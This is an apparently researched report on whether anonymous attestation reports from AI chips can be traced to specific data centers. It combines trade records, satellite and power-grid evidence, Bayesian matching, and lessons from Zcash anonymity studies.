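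Nvidia visited twelve facilities and told the US government that everything was in its place. Bloomberg compared this account with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through other companies. Nvidia then told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips the warehouses contained. Two of the eight data-center companies that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's hardware.

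The trade records show that large numbers of chips reached Megaspeed's companies, but they don't show that Megaspeed sent any to China, which is the allegation under investigation. Megaspeed denies the allegation, and the US government had announced no charges against the company by late November 2026, but the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist that month, citing the risk of diversion. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, company documents that came to light later record $13.3 billion in deals but don't identify who used the computing capacity or show that hardware went to China.

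In the other case, Bloomberg started from a single rack in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which gave the manufacturer, Taiwan's Gigabyte, and a model name that matched a GB300 rack with 72 chips. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

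Bloomberg also found a shipment worth $11 million that another company at the same site had received by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis". But their product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, which is too much for a storage chassis but typical of a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. The code and price are good evidence that the label was wrong, but they don't prove what the shipment contained. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

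The serial number identified the manufacturer within minutes, but only Gigabyte could have named its customer. An anonymous signature would withhold the serial number, but anyone could still find that number in a loan filing and learn that one rack of that model was at that site.

Outsiders can also trace small consignments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit, used trade data and government records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one Hopper server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

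### How a match goes wrong

Once chips are resold, the original invoice no longer shows who operates them. Singapore's authorities investigated servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the law minister said he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to The Standard's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. TrendForce's *Singapore Reportedly Probes NVIDIA Chip Shipments to Malaysia over China Diversion Concerns* (2025) reports that the suspects had allegedly misled the server suppliers about the end users. So even an honest supplier can record the wrong company from the start. Resellers also hold stock, so a recent sale may involve chips that crossed the border long before.

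Some sellers relabel the goods. In a Texas case, a smuggling ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Even accurate customs codes can be too broad to identify AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that Taiwan's public export figures put AI servers under the same heading as cheap laptops. An observer can see a surge under that heading but can't tell how many AI chips it contains.

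Chips in a warehouse appear in import records but send no reports. Suppose that Megaspeed's 136,000 chips included the 50,000 that Nvidia had left out, and that all 50,000 were still in boxes. Only 86,000 could have reported, and an observer looking for 136,000 reports would have missed the company. Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks but no GPUs, according to a government official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, but the empty racks show only that the chips weren't in that office.

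Leasing is perhaps the most common source of error, and it is usually lawful. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Import records for those sites may name a landlord or a cloud company that has no part in the computing done there. Tenants also change. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that, after the US investigation began, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company. An observer using a tenant list from before the change would attribute the new tenant's reports to Megaspeed.

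These errors hide some operators, but an operator can't count on them, and a wrong match may bring suspicion on someone else. They matter less once an observer has matched a batch to a company by some other means, because the observer can then use later changes in the count to track how that company is growing.

### Hiding the count

The simplest defence is for each site to check its own chips and send one report. The verifier then learns only how many sites took part. If the report states the number of chips, that number can identify the site as before. If it doesn't, the verifier gets no total, and an operator could take chips out of the scheme without anyone noticing. The verifier also has to trust whatever checks the chips on the operator's premises.

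A site could instead report only which size band it falls in. Suppose the five largest sites each send one report, and count each H100-equivalent as one chip. Two of the sites have between one and two million chips, and three have between half a million and one million. The verifier's uncertainty about who sent a report then falls from 2.32 bits to an average of 1.35, which gives an effective anonymity set of 2.5 sites. The benefit is that the verifier learns the five sites have between 3.5 and 7 million chips in total, compared with a true figure of 4.85 million.

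That range may be good enough for a survey of world capacity, but it is little use for detecting cheating, because diverting 1 per cent of a site's chips would almost never move the site into another band. Narrower bands would give a more precise total but put fewer sites in each band. A site that grows across a boundary also reveals its approximate size at that moment.

With padding, every site sends the same number of reports. The verifier would discard dummy reports without valid signatures, so some chips would have to sign more than once. The verifier would then have to give up basenames, because a basename reveals when a chip signs twice. If all five sites sent as many reports as Colossus 2, the total would be about 7.4 million, 52 per cent more than the true number of chips. If they instead sent only as many as the smallest site, the total would be 21 per cent too low, and about 700,000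 chips at Colossus 2 would never report.

A trusted party could record the padding and subtract it, so the verifier would still receive an exact total. But anyone with two exact totals could subtract one from the other and again learn the size of the next site to open. Any method that produces exact totals has this problem, however well it hides the separate counts. Operators can avoid it only if the verifier accepts less accuracy, such as through added noise or less frequent totals.

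Staggered enrolment makes a new site harder to notice. Instead of adding 100,000 chips overnight, an operator could enrol 1,000 a day for 100 days. This works if several other sites are growing at a similar rate. If no other site is changing, the verifier can add up the daily increases and get 100,000.

Until the last chip has enrolled, the verifier's total is too low. Over the 100 days, chips waiting to enrol accumulate about five million chip-days. At the $10^{15}$ operations a second in Gloria Z's example, they could do $4.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than 400 times the draft treaty's strict threshold. The verifier could require chips to stay idle until they enrol, but few operators would leave such expensive hardware unused to hide a building's size, since satellites can photograph the building anyway.

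A less demanding variant is for every operator to enrol new chips and retire old ones on the same day each quarter, so that changes in different fleets coincide and defeat differencing. The total would be accurate on that day but up to three months out of date before the next one. This schedule would protect operators from the verifier only in quarters when several fleets changed. It would protect them less from the vendor, which could subtract the deliveries in its own ledger from the quarter's increase.

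## Power, permit and satellite records

Operators can hide how many attestation reports they send, but they still have to cool their chips. Large AI data centers are easy to find, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), because the chillers that protect billions of dollars of equipment are too big to conceal. Anyone can buy satellite images of these sites, and in the United States permits and utility documents often supply more detail.

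These records mostly describe buildings. An observer can use them to list the sites that could have sent a report and estimate the size of each. Other records, such as electricity readings, change with the work done inside. An observer could match those with the reports, but far fewer people can see them.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, announcement or permit that names a town or county, then searches satellite images of the area. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

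The search does need that first hint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even large data centers can look too generic to find from scratch. (Its author had also worked on Epoch's images, so the two accounts are not independent.)

To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch first works out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. It has a statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of products, that predicts this from the type of cooling and the number and size of the fans. Two formulas then give the power:

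$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{total power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

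An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 211.7 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

Epoch could compare its model's predictions with a true cooling figure in only two cases. Where it had another reference, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. That range may overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data. Based on the product specifications alone, the true capacity could be twice or half the prediction.

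The last step converts power into chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times 1.74}$$

The factor of 1.74, which Epoch bases on Nvidia's GB200 rack, covers the other equipment each chip needs, such as ordinary processors and networking.

Epoch had six sources on the power of Stargate Abilene in Texas, some of them direct reports and others from Epoch's own models. The sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

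1. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts have a total power of 1,176 megawatts.
2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 824 megawatts, so total power is about 1.43 times IT power.
3. A GB200 chip can draw up to 1,200 watts. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2,088 watts.
4. Dividing 824 megawatts by 2,088 watts gives about 395,000 chips.

Crusoe, the company that built the site, disclosed that each building has 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 400,000 in all. Epoch probably used that disclosure to choose its power estimate, so the close match isn't an independent test. An observer who had only the range of 139 to 190 megawatts would have estimated between 373,000 and 510,000 chips.

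A wrong guess about the type of chip can distort an estimate of computing capacity more than a wrong guess about power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts that site's IT power at 169 megawatts, almost the same as the 170 megawatts at Huawei's Horinger campus. But Epoch estimates that Horinger has about two and a half times the computing capacity, because it believes Zhangbei uses the weaker H20s.

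Power estimates based on cooling equipment can also be wrong. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

### Permits, utility documents and company names

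Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit for its backup power. Local governments in the United States often publish the permit applications, which can include blueprints, the address, the owner, and the number and capacity of the generators. Many operators install enough backup for the whole site, but some install much less, and Epoch says this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. An observer who counted only the generators would underestimate the power capacity of those sites.

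*How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, searched through hundreds of such files. Anyone can download the queues of power plants waiting for a grid connection, but Cleanview found no equivalent for data centers. Three people spent most of a summer building its first list from state permits in Virginia and Texas, county archives in California, investor presentations and local news.

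Buyers often conceal their names. Cleanview found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database under the name "Longhorn Data Center", and Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC. These names rarely hide the building, and they hide the buyer only until another document connects the two, perhaps a developer's zoning request to the county or its report to investors about a new tenant.

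Utilities also publish some information. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water marked two substations on a satellite image of xAI's first Colossus site, with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. A later image showed a third substation about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matched the extra power that the utility had said xAI would receive. Epoch used the site's cooling to estimate its total power at about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

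Permits and announcements describe plans, and images can show whether the company followed them. The Federation recounts that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in early 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later moved the first phase to December 2026. An observer who relied on the first announcement would have counted the site as a candidate before it could send a report.

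Even an accurate power figure can be hard to interpret, because companies do not always say whether they mean IT power or total power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that the developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimates the total at about 2 gigawatts.

### Records that change with the work inside

A list of sites and their sizes can narrow down who sent a batch of reports, as in the earlier examples with counts. To use the intersection attack, an observer also needs to know when something happened at each site.

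| Record | Who normally has it | How often it is new | What it could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite image | Anyone who pays | Weeks or months | A new building that starts to report |
| Thermal image | Someone with a drone nearby, or a satellite customer | On request | A building that is running or idle |
| Site meter or substation load | The operator, the utility and the grid operator | Seconds to minutes | A job that starts, stops or fails |
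| Report on a grid disturbance | Regulators, and later the public | After the event | Sites that stop reporting together |
| Demand for a whole region | Often the public | Usually hours | Little from any one site |

Ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a finished site changes little from above, that cars show only that staff are probably there, and that an image can't show how fast a cooling fan is spinning. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so few outsiders could afford daily images of every site.

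Heat is a better sign of activity. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started operating. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The Federation suggests the satellite could detect heat from walls, chillers and substations, but lists this as future research. A single image would show only that a building was warm when the satellite passed.

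Even continuous electricity readings don't directly give the number of working chips. Epoch says sites typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity. Cooling also takes more power in hot weather. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) found that the cooling load at a Meta data center rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the company's plans.

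In July 2024, about 1.5 gigawatts of data-center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). If chips had been sending anonymous reports then, a verifier could have used the precise time of the drop to look for groups of reports that stopped together. But data centers have backup power, so many chips may have kept running. If some did stop, the timing would have linked them to a region with many data centers rather than to one company.

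### Why training makes power demand swing

An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, and their fluctuations in power use mostly cancel out. Suppose the power use of 10,000 servers varies independently by 500 watts each. Their total typically varies by only 50 kilowatts, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of their number. If all 10,000 rise and fall together, the total varies by 5 megawatts.

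Chips training a large model raise and lower their power use together. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next step until the exchange is finished. They use much less power while they wait. Chips also pause together when the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model that lets engineers restart after a fault. Serving a finished model to users tends to cause smaller swings in power use because fewer servers work in step.

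Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe load swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. In one of their examples, a site's load moves between 50 and 100 per cent of its rated value once a second, and they cite reports of swings from 10 to 100 per cent. *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. This can happen every few seconds at the end of a training step, and every few minutes because of checkpoints, restarts or faults.

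These figures are better evidence that large swings occur than of how large they are at a typical site. Krajacic and colleagues note that earlier researchers usually assumed a simple square wave because they lacked real data. The figures also come from engineers who worry about damage to the grid and so have good reason to concentrate on the worst cases.

### Who can see the swings

Utilities and grid operators monitor substations through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which can record power every second. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings could reveal that several campuses were sharing one training job. Standard alarms can't detect this because they check each substation separately.

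Their method first removes slow changes in demand, such as those from cooling. It then measures how much the remaining variation at $N$ substations follows a single pattern. If the loads vary by equal amounts and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the resulting index is

$$\text{SI} = \frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}$$

For three campuses, the index is 0.33 if their loads are uncorrelated, 0.87 if $\rho$ is 0.8, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The same calculation gives each substation's contribution to the shared pattern, so the utility can identify the participating campuses.

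Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with three AI data centers, and it distinguished shared episodes from normal operation much better than chance. They have not shown that it works on a real grid. They describe power rising when results are exchanged, whereas Ardestani and colleagues describe a dip at Meta's site. The method should work either way because it detects only whether loads move together. It is weaker for episodes shorter than ten seconds, and readings taken once a second can't properly follow a swing that repeats every second.

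If the method works in practice, it could weaken the anonymity of a company that rents space on several campuses. A utility that saw synchronized training at two campuses would have good reason to think they had the same user, even if they had different owners.

A utility that monitors only one site could link that site to its reports if it also had the verifier's arrival times. Suppose 64 sites each start a large job once every ten days, at random times, and each job begins with a check that sends a batch of reports. A utility serving one of these sites sees the site's load jump at 14:00. There is only about a 2 per cent chance that any of the other 63 started a job within the same five minutes, so a batch that arrived then almost certainly came from the utility's customer. A state that could demand both the utility's and the verifier's records could make the match.

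The public usually can't see how much power a single data center uses, because utilities normally keep each customer's readings confidential and published demand figures cover whole regions. In a region that uses 50,000 megawatts, a 100-megawatt change at one site is 0.2 per cent of the total, and ordinary changes in demand would easily hide it. Anyone can measure the voltage and frequency at a wall socket, and a large enough oscillation could show up there. Krajacic and colleagues cite methods for locating the source of an oscillation, but there is no known case of an outsider using a wall socket to identify an AI data center or its training job.

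Even the operator may lack sufficiently detailed power readings. Meta's engineers considered using their own power monitoring to detect the dips in a training run, but found it too slow.

### Smoothing, batteries and shared meters

Meta's engineers solved the problem with software that gives idle chips useless work. It runs all the time and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. It also times its own instructions. When they slow down, the chip is busy with real training, so the software does less of this work. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from the site's power demand and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent.

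Power smoothing is designed to protect the grid and data center equipment. It would also hide swings in power use from the utility, but hiding a whole idle day would be expensive. If each of the 83,000 chips in Meta's cluster drew 800 watts while doing no real work, the chips would use about 1,600 megawatt-hours a day.

Batteries are similarly limited to hiding short changes in demand. If a site's demand drops by 75 megawatts for ten seconds, a battery needs to absorb only about 0.2 megawatt-hours to hide the dip. To hide a drop of the same size during a week-long gap between jobs, it would need to absorb 12,600 megawatt-hours. A utility could therefore still see when a large job began and ended, even if it lost the second-by-second pattern. More sites will probably smooth out their fast swings anyway to meet connection requirements. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*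 (2026) describes requirements that would limit how strongly a site's demand can oscillate.

On-site generation hides more of a site's power use from the utility. On-site gas plants are planned for at least three of the seven Stargate sites, and the grid operator cannot measure the load of a site that never draws from the grid. But the turbines need air permits, and the gas supplier can see how much gas the site burns. Abilene uses both gas and grid power, so the utility sees only part of its demand.

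If several tenants share one meter, the utility sees only the sum of their loads. It might still separate two training jobs whose power draw swings at different rates, but it would not know which tenant ran which. Neighbouring sites can also be confused with each other. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site, which Crusoe is also developing. An observer using a thermal image or regional reading that didn't separate the two sites could attribute one company's work to the other.

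Measuring a site separately doesn't reveal a secret tenant. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Permits are much harder to find in many countries outside the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study by Ben Cottier of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which shows how much can be learned from satellite images without permits. Epoch AI concluded that two of the campus's three zones were for AI, based on their cooling capacity, and that the third was not.

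Epoch then dated the opening of each building from small details in satellite images. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the image. Such fringes appeared on some of Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above Building 1 but not above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May, Building 4 was finished, its fans were moving and cars were parked in front. Building 5 was running by August, which brought the campus to its estimated 170 megawatts.

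These signs show that a building is running, but not how many chips are in it. To estimate that number, Epoch relied partly on a report that racks in the wider Horinger district were about 76 per cent full. It applied this percentage to Building 6, which is due in 2028 and can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, and got an estimate of 76,000. But any one building could be much fuller or emptier than the district average.

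Local officials announced that Building 2 had completed a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September. Epoch took this to mean that construction was finished, allowed three months for installing servers, and estimated that the building would open on 22 December 2026.

This is enough to list Horinger as a candidate with an approximate size, but the dates are too vague to identify it quickly. Epoch's images show only that Building 4 opened between 5 March and 12 May, a window of 68 days. Suppose 64 sites each open two buildings a year at random times, and a verifier sees a new group of reports begin in April. If the verifier has equally infrequent images of every site, each wrong site has about a 31 per cent chance of matching the timing, so the event provides only 1.7 bits of identifying information. If the verifier knew every opening to the day, that chance would fall to about 0.5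 per cent and the event would provide 7.5 bits, more than the 6 needed to identify one site among 64.

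## What the channels reveal together

An opening date known only to within two months rarely identifies a site by itself, but an observer can combine it with other clues, such as the delay of a reply, the number of reports or the time of a power cut. An intersection attack combines them crudely, by ruling out every site that doesn't fit one of them. With Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the observer can instead adjust each site's probability according to how well it fits.

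### Multiplying and rescaling

Suppose the observer gives each site $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being the sender, and then learns a new clue. For each site, it estimates the clue's likelihood $\ell_i$, which is the probability of seeing that clue if site $i$ were the sender. It multiplies $p_i$ by $\ell_i$ and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j}$$

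The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because only their ratios matter. The new probabilities then become the starting point for the next clue.

*The Bayesian Traffic Analysis of Mix Networks*, by Troncoso and Danezis, combines several known attacks on mixes into one model of this kind, so that an observer could use, for example, users' social relations together with the way messages are routed. Danezis and Troncoso found that related models, called Vida, competed well with established long-term attacks and gave reliable estimates of their own error.

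### Sixteen sites

Suppose 16 sites are equally likely to have sent a series of reports, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. All the likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

The delay of the replies suggests that they come from a region with four of the sites. Because delay is an imperfect guide, the observer assigns 90 per cent of the probability to those four sites and 10 per cent to the other twelve, divided equally within each group. Each site in the region now has a probability of 22.5 per cent, and each site elsewhere has about 0.8 per cent.

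The observer then counts the reports. The true site, one neighbour in the region and three sites elsewhere are about the right size, and each would produce such a count with probability 0.8. For each of the other eleven sites, the probability is 0.1. Multiplying the true site's previous probability, 0.225, by 0.8 gives $0.225 \times 0.8 = 0.18$. The corresponding products for all 16 sites add up to 0.4325, so the true site and its neighbour each have a new probability of $0.18 / 0.4325$, or 42 per cent.

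One night the reports stop for an hour, and a local newspaper says that the true site's campus lost power in that hour. Backup power might have kept the chips running, so the likelihood of a gap in that hour is only 0.5 if the reports come from that campus, compared with 0.01 if they come from any other site. The probability of the true site rises to 97 per cent.

| | Start | After the delay | After the count | After the outage |
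|---|---|---|---|---|
| True site | 6.25% | 22.5% | 41.6% | 97.3% |
| Neighbour of similar size | 6.25% | 22.5% | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| Each of 2 other sites in the region | 6.25% | 22.5% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Each of 3 similar sites elsewhere | 6.25% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| Each of 9 other sites elsewhere | 6.25% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Entropy | 4 bits | 2.6 bits | 1.9 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Effective anonymity set | 16 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

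The outage alone would have raised the probability the observer assigned to the true site from 6 to 77 per cent, which is most of the total increase. An operator that hid its delay and its count but not its gaps would therefore gain less protection than it might expect.

The figure of 0.01 applies when the observer noticed one gap and checked one hour. But an observer who searched a hundred outages for any that matched a gap would expect about one match by chance, even if none of them had affected the sender.

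### Weak clues and repeated clues

Suppose the newspaper gives only the week of the outage, and any site has a 25 per cent chance of a gap in a given week. The probability assigned to the true site then rises from 42 to only 59 per cent, and 1.6 bits of uncertainty remain.

The difference is clearest in odds, the probability that the site is the sender divided by the probability that it is not. Before the outage, the true site's odds are 0.71. If the clue has the same likelihood for every other site, the observer can multiply these odds by the ratio of the clue's likelihood for the true site to its likelihood for any other site. The exact hour gives a ratio of 50 and odds of 36, while the week gives a ratio of 2 and odds of 1.4.

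Suppose the observer finds the week of the outage in a newspaper, on a trade website and in a market report. All three copied it from one press release. If the observer treats them as three separate clues, it multiplies the odds by 2 three times and becomes 85 per cent sure of the true site, when the evidence supports only 59 per cent.

Counting a source more than once does more harm when the source is wrong. If the press release named the neighbour by mistake, the same arithmetic would make the observer 85 per cent sure of the neighbour and leave the true site at 11 per cent. If the observer counted the press release only once, those figures would be 59 and 29 per cent, and the observer might keep looking.

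For two clues $a$ and $b$, the correct likelihood is

$$P(a, b \mid i) = P(a \mid i)\,P(b \mid i, a)$$

The last term is the probability of $b$ if site $i$ is the sender and the observer already knows $a$. If $b$ is a copy of $a$, that probability is 1 for every site, so the observer learns nothing more about the sender from $b$.

Copies are sometimes hard to recognise. An observer might match a count of reports to Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene and then treat Crusoe's chip count as confirmation, although the two figures are probably not independent. Two independent records can also reveal the same fact. If the outage in the example had been a grid failure affecting all four sites in the region equally, its exact hour would have raised the probability of the true site only to 44 per cent, because the delay had already pointed to that region.

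### From the site to the tenant and the job

An observer who is 97 per cent sure of a site may still not know which tenant's work is running there. Suppose three tenants rent 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the true site's chips, and the reports are equally likely to come from any chip there. The observer's best guess at the tenant is then right only 49 per cent of the time. If each of the other 15 sites has one tenant of its own, the observer has 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the site but 1.7 bits about the tenant.

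The company can also be easier to identify than the site. If one company ran both the true site and its similar-sized neighbour, the observer would have been 83 per cent sure of that company before hearing about the outage.

The job the chips are running is harder to identify. A burst of attestation reports after a quiet week could mean that a new training run has started, but a firmware update or a change of tenant could look the same. Power readings might show that many chips were working in step, which suggests training, but they would not show which model the company was training or what it was for.

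### Habits in a system with strong cryptography

The best-documented case of users weakening their own anonymity even though the cryptography worked is Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016. Its users can move coins into a "shielded pool", where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a payment is valid without revealing which coins it spends. Payments within the pool hide the sender, recipient and amount, but deposits and withdrawals publicly show the amount and an ordinary address. Every new coin had to pass through the pool once, so the developers argued that a withdrawal could involve any coin ever created.

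Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues tested that argument in *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), using the 2.2 million transactions on the public ledger up to 21 January 2018. Only 15 per cent of these transactions involved the pool, and 0.3 per cent took place entirely inside it. The researchers then tried to match withdrawals with the people who had made the deposits.

- The founders, who received a fifth of all new coins, usually deposited exactly 249.9999 coins at a time. Nobody withdrew that amount, but there were 1,953 withdrawals of exactly 250.0001, nearly all spaced 6 to 10 blocks apart, as most of the deposits had been. Kappos and colleagues attributed these withdrawals to the founders.
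- Miners, who earn new coins by maintaining the ledger, often work in groups and share the proceeds. If a withdrawal paid more than a hundred addresses and one of them belonged to a known group, they attributed it to that group.
- If an amount went in exactly once and came out exactly once soon afterwards, they linked the two.

The rules for founders and miners together accounted for 65.6 per cent of the value withdrawn. Matching unique amounts linked 28.5 per cent of all coins ever deposited, but the other rules had already linked 87 per cent of those coins, so the total rose only to 69.1 per cent. Kappos and colleagues took this overlap as a sign that their rules were sound. That seems reasonable, since the rules relied on different patterns, but the researchers couldn't confirm any attribution to the founders without asking the founders themselves.

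*An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* reports a 69.1 per cent reduction in the anonymity set, measured by value rather than by number of users. If every coin had been equally likely, each remaining user would have lost 1.7 bits of anonymity, which still leaves a large crowd when there are millions of coins. The same reduction would leave 31 of 99 equally likely sites, and one or two of five. Founders and miners may not have cared about being recognised, but once an observer could exclude their coins, everyone else had fewer coins to hide among. An AI operator with recognisable habits would likewise shrink the anonymity set of its rivals.

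Kappos and colleagues also tried combining clues about individuals. The Shadow Brokers, a hacker group, sold stolen tools and published their prices in Zcash. The researchers looked for new or occasional users who had deposited those amounts, and found 24 candidate clusters of addresses. One had deposited 100 coins in June 2017, 200 in July and 500 in August, which matched the published prices. At least four of the 24 were probably false matches, including one that deposited its coins before the Shadow Brokers accepted Zcash.

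### Zcash since 2018

Kappos and colleagues shared their findings with Zcash's creators, and the founders changed how they moved their coins. In *Privacy Aspects and Subliminal Channels in Zcash* (2019), Biryukov, Feher and Vitto removed the easily recognised mining transactions and matched unique amounts among the rest. They linked 8,954 of the remaining 107,772 withdrawals, or about 8 per cent. To estimate how often such a match would be wrong, they took amounts that were unique in the first half of the ledger and found that 14.7 per cent of them recurred in the second half.

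The pool is also much larger than in January 2018, when it held 3.6 per cent of all coins. The shielded share rose from 11 per cent at the start of 2025 to around 30 per cent, according to Coin Metrics' *Zcash’s Breakout and the Revival of On-Chain Privacy*, and Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) puts it at 26.3 per cent. The 69.1 per cent figure describes the pool that Kappos and colleagues studied, which no longer works. An upgrade on 5 November 2026 made the last 12,224 coins in it unspendable, according to The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026).

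Some of the leakage remains because Zcash needs it for auditing. Zodl, which makes a Zcash wallet, explains in *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* that when coins move from one shielded pool to another, the amount becomes public so that anyone can check that no pool releases more coins than it received. A verifier of AI chips wants exact counts for much the same reason. Zodl has planned a feature that splits a user's balance into standard amounts and sends them at random times. Zodl says it will also keep these transfers separate from the wallet's other connections.

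Newer systems leak in similar ways. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Anonymity Gap*, examined 186,356 withdrawals from shielded pools on other blockchains. They used only what the protocols make public, such as the type of token withdrawn, and not users' habits. This data alone shrank the average anonymity set by 40 to 59 per cent, depending on the pool, and left 1,228 withdrawals with only one possible source address. They did not estimate which of the remaining addresses were more likely, because that would need an explicit probability model.

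### How payments differ from attestation

None of these percentages carries over to AI chips. Anyone can download a payment ledger and search it for years, while attestation reports go only to the verifier unless someone shares or leaks them. Zcash deposits and withdrawals are exact entries in the same ledger, whereas an observer of chips would have to match reports with outside records, such as power readings and customs forms, which contain more errors.

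Other differences make attestation easier to trace. A Zcash user can choose a common amount and wait a month before withdrawing it, but a cluster has to report when the verifier asks. If every chip signs, the size of the fleet determines the number of reports. There are also far fewer candidates, and a company can't easily move its chips, whereas a Zcash user can open a new address in seconds.

### A test with known senders

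Measuring how much anonymity AI chips would have requires collecting reports from known senders, giving them to observers without the names, and counting how often the observers identify the right site. There is no known test of this kind. The reports could come from operators who consent, or from a simulation of real sites. Biryukov and colleagues set a small precedent by confirming their active attacks on their own transactions. A company with ten campuses could hire outsiders to try to tell its campuses apart, without involving a rival.

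The result would depend on what each observer was allowed to see, so the organisers should define that in advance.

| Observer in the test | Records it receives |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | Reports, arrival times and the relay's address |
| Verifier with public records | The same, plus site lists, permits and news of outages |
| Verifier with the vendor | The same, plus sales and shipment records |
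| State | The same, plus carrier and utility readings |

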